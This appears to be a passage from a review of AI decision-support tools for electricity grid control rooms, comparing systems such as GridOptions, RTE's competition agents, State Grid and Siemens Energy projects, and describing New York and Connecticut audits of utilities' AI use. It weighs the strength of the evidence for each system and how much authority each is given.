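The abstract contains no results. It does not report the number of scenarios tested, a failure rate or a comparison with operators working alone. It describes verification but does not mention live dispatching, which suggests that the work belongs to the simulation stages. Six of the ten authors work at the China Electric Power Research Institute, which also funded the project, so an outside group would have to repeat the tests to provide independent evidence.

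The two named tasks would need separate results. An operator may have minutes to relieve an overloaded line, but automatic controls handle most of a frequency drop before anyone could read a recommendation. Averaging the two tasks could make the operator and machine together look effective when the automatic controls had corrected most of the frequency drop. A useful report would give the time available in each scenario and the results for the operator alone, the machine alone and the two together.

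### Systems in service and on trial

The systems below range from laboratory plans to software that runs switching steps on a real network.

| System | Task | Authority | Tests reported | Independent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions, TenneT | Relieve expected congestion by switching | Advice only | Usability test with eight operators | None reported |
| Competition agents, RTE | Keep a simulated grid running | None on a real grid | Secret scenarios in Grid2Op | Entries from outside teams, in simulation only |
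| Copy of dispatching systems, State Grid Zhejiang | Test upgrades and train staff | None on the live grid | More than 30 problems found | None reported |
| Weekly risk analysis, Henan | Find risks and prepare responses | Not specified; probably advice | Shares of risks avoided or analysed | None reported |
| Maintenance switching, Guangzhou | Draft and check orders, then run programmed steps | Automatic within written procedures | Staff report safer and faster work | None reported |
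| Switching adviser, Siemens Energy and partners | Generate and rank switching options | Operators review every recommendation | Comparison with power-flow methods planned | No results yet |
| Tools from PNNL and Amazon | Sort information and support decisions in disruptions | Laboratory tests | Scenarios in a replica control room planned | No results yet |

GridOptions has come furthest among the decision aids for transmission grids. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* calls it one of the first AI-based decision aids deployed in a control room and describes such deployment as still at a very early stage. A 2024 conference paper on the tool, cited in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), describes its use for congestion expected the next day. Operators therefore have hours to study its advice. The framework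 paper says the tool still has to be connected to other control-room software and extended to other time frames, up to real time.

*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that GridOptions showed even simple switching strategies could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20 percent. If this refers to the load on a line, a line rated at 500 MW and carrying 550 MW would drop to between 440 and 495 MW, which would end the overload. The figure describes what switching could achieve, not how much congestion operators avoided because they had the tool.

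According to the same paper, GridOptions screens its options with fast power-flow calculations. This makes the tool easier to trust, because engineers understand these calculations and can repeat them. For the same reason, the tool's record in the control room is only weak evidence for aids that use a neural network to assess whether an action is safe.

RTE's competitions tested outside teams' programs on unseen scenarios. The results are stronger evidence than a company's evaluation of its own product, but none came from a live control room.

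Engineers built a system for State Grid's network in China's Henan province that fits into existing dispatching procedures and looks mainly at the coming week. It groups similar grid states for engineers to analyse together and prepares responses in advance. Xu and colleagues report that, in risk analysis for equipment at 220 kV and above, it achieved initial avoidance for 50 percent and automatic analysis for 40 percent. It recognises dangerous patterns within seconds and identified the risk of a 0.23 Hz disturbance at several points on the grid, presumably an oscillation that repeats about every four seconds.

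These figures are hard to interpret because the review does not explain whether the percentages refer to risks, pieces of equipment or weeks, or how many of the risks planners would have found anyway. Xu and colleagues work for a different company, China Southern Power Grid, but they repeat the published figures and did not test the system themselves.

The Guangzhou maintenance system, which belongs to a bureau of China Southern Power Grid, has more authority than the others because it runs switching steps itself. A good record there would support automating routine switching, but it would be little evidence that a program can choose a remedy for an unfamiliar overload.

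The American projects are at an earlier stage. In July 2026, the US Department of Energy announced 278 projects under its Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in research. In one of them, Siemens Energy is working with a Florida utility, the Orlando Utilities Commission, and with the University of Virginia and Los Alamos National Laboratory. POWER reports that their software will rank switching options by risk, technical constraints and operators' preferences. The first phase should produce an open-source prototype, which anyone could then test.

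The project aims to show that AI can give faster recommendations that operators will accept. Acceptance alone is a poor measure, because an operator who approves everything gives the AI a perfect score. The researchers could add a few unsafe or needlessly expensive recommendations and count how often operators reject them. The planned comparison with conventional power-flow methods would test the recommendations themselves.

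PNNL and Amazon plan to develop and evaluate their tools in PNNL's operations centre, using scenarios such as storms and attacks on the grid. Intended uses include choosing where to shut off power during wildfires and keeping it flowing during a hurricane. Todd Hay, a PNNL researcher quoted by AZoM, wants to support human oversight without giving operators too much information. AZoM's account quotes only people who work for the two partners and reports no results.

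Hay also argues that people cannot keep up with data centres, whose demand can change within tens of milliseconds, so control rooms need automated tools and decision support. A tool that summarises information for an operator cannot help that quickly either, but it could warn the operator beforehand that a sudden change would leave the grid short of reserves. Automatic controls would still have to respond to the change itself, and the two functions need different tests.

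### Audits of utilities' AI use

Regulators have begun to ask where utilities use AI, which they need to know before they can ask how well it works. New York's Public Service Commission launched an audit of AI use by electricity, gas and water companies on 17 September 2026 (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The companies must file their first reports within 60 days, by mid-November, and then report twice a year.

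According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, each company must list every use of AI in its operations and disclose its policies, procedures and protocols. The commission will compare these with commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance. Its concerns include invented information, wrong settings, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", which presumably means a program works in familiar conditions but fails in others.

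The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Wind forecasting software clearly fits. Ordinary optimal power flow software arguably does too, because it recommends a pattern of generation for a given objective, although control rooms used it long before neural networks. Two companies with the same software could therefore file lists of very different lengths, and the commission would have to decide what counts as AI before comparing them.

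Most uses reported so far are outside dispatching. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data on vegetation, and National Grid has a system that helps free up capacity for large new customers. National Grid also told WXXI News that it has policies and controls to protect customer data and comply with the law, a claim the commission can now check against the documents.

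Wilden similarly reports that utilities in general use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven results and outputs nobody can audit limit broader use.

Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel have petitioned for a similar review, citing statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). According to WSHU, the petition also requests information on outside suppliers, which matters when a supplier can change a model that a utility has already tested.

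The New York order requires inventories and policies but not performance tests, so a company can comply without measuring how often its program is wrong. For any system that enters a control room, the commission could use the twice-yearly report to ask which version is running, what the system may do without approval, how many emergencies it has handled, and how many errors and overrides there were.
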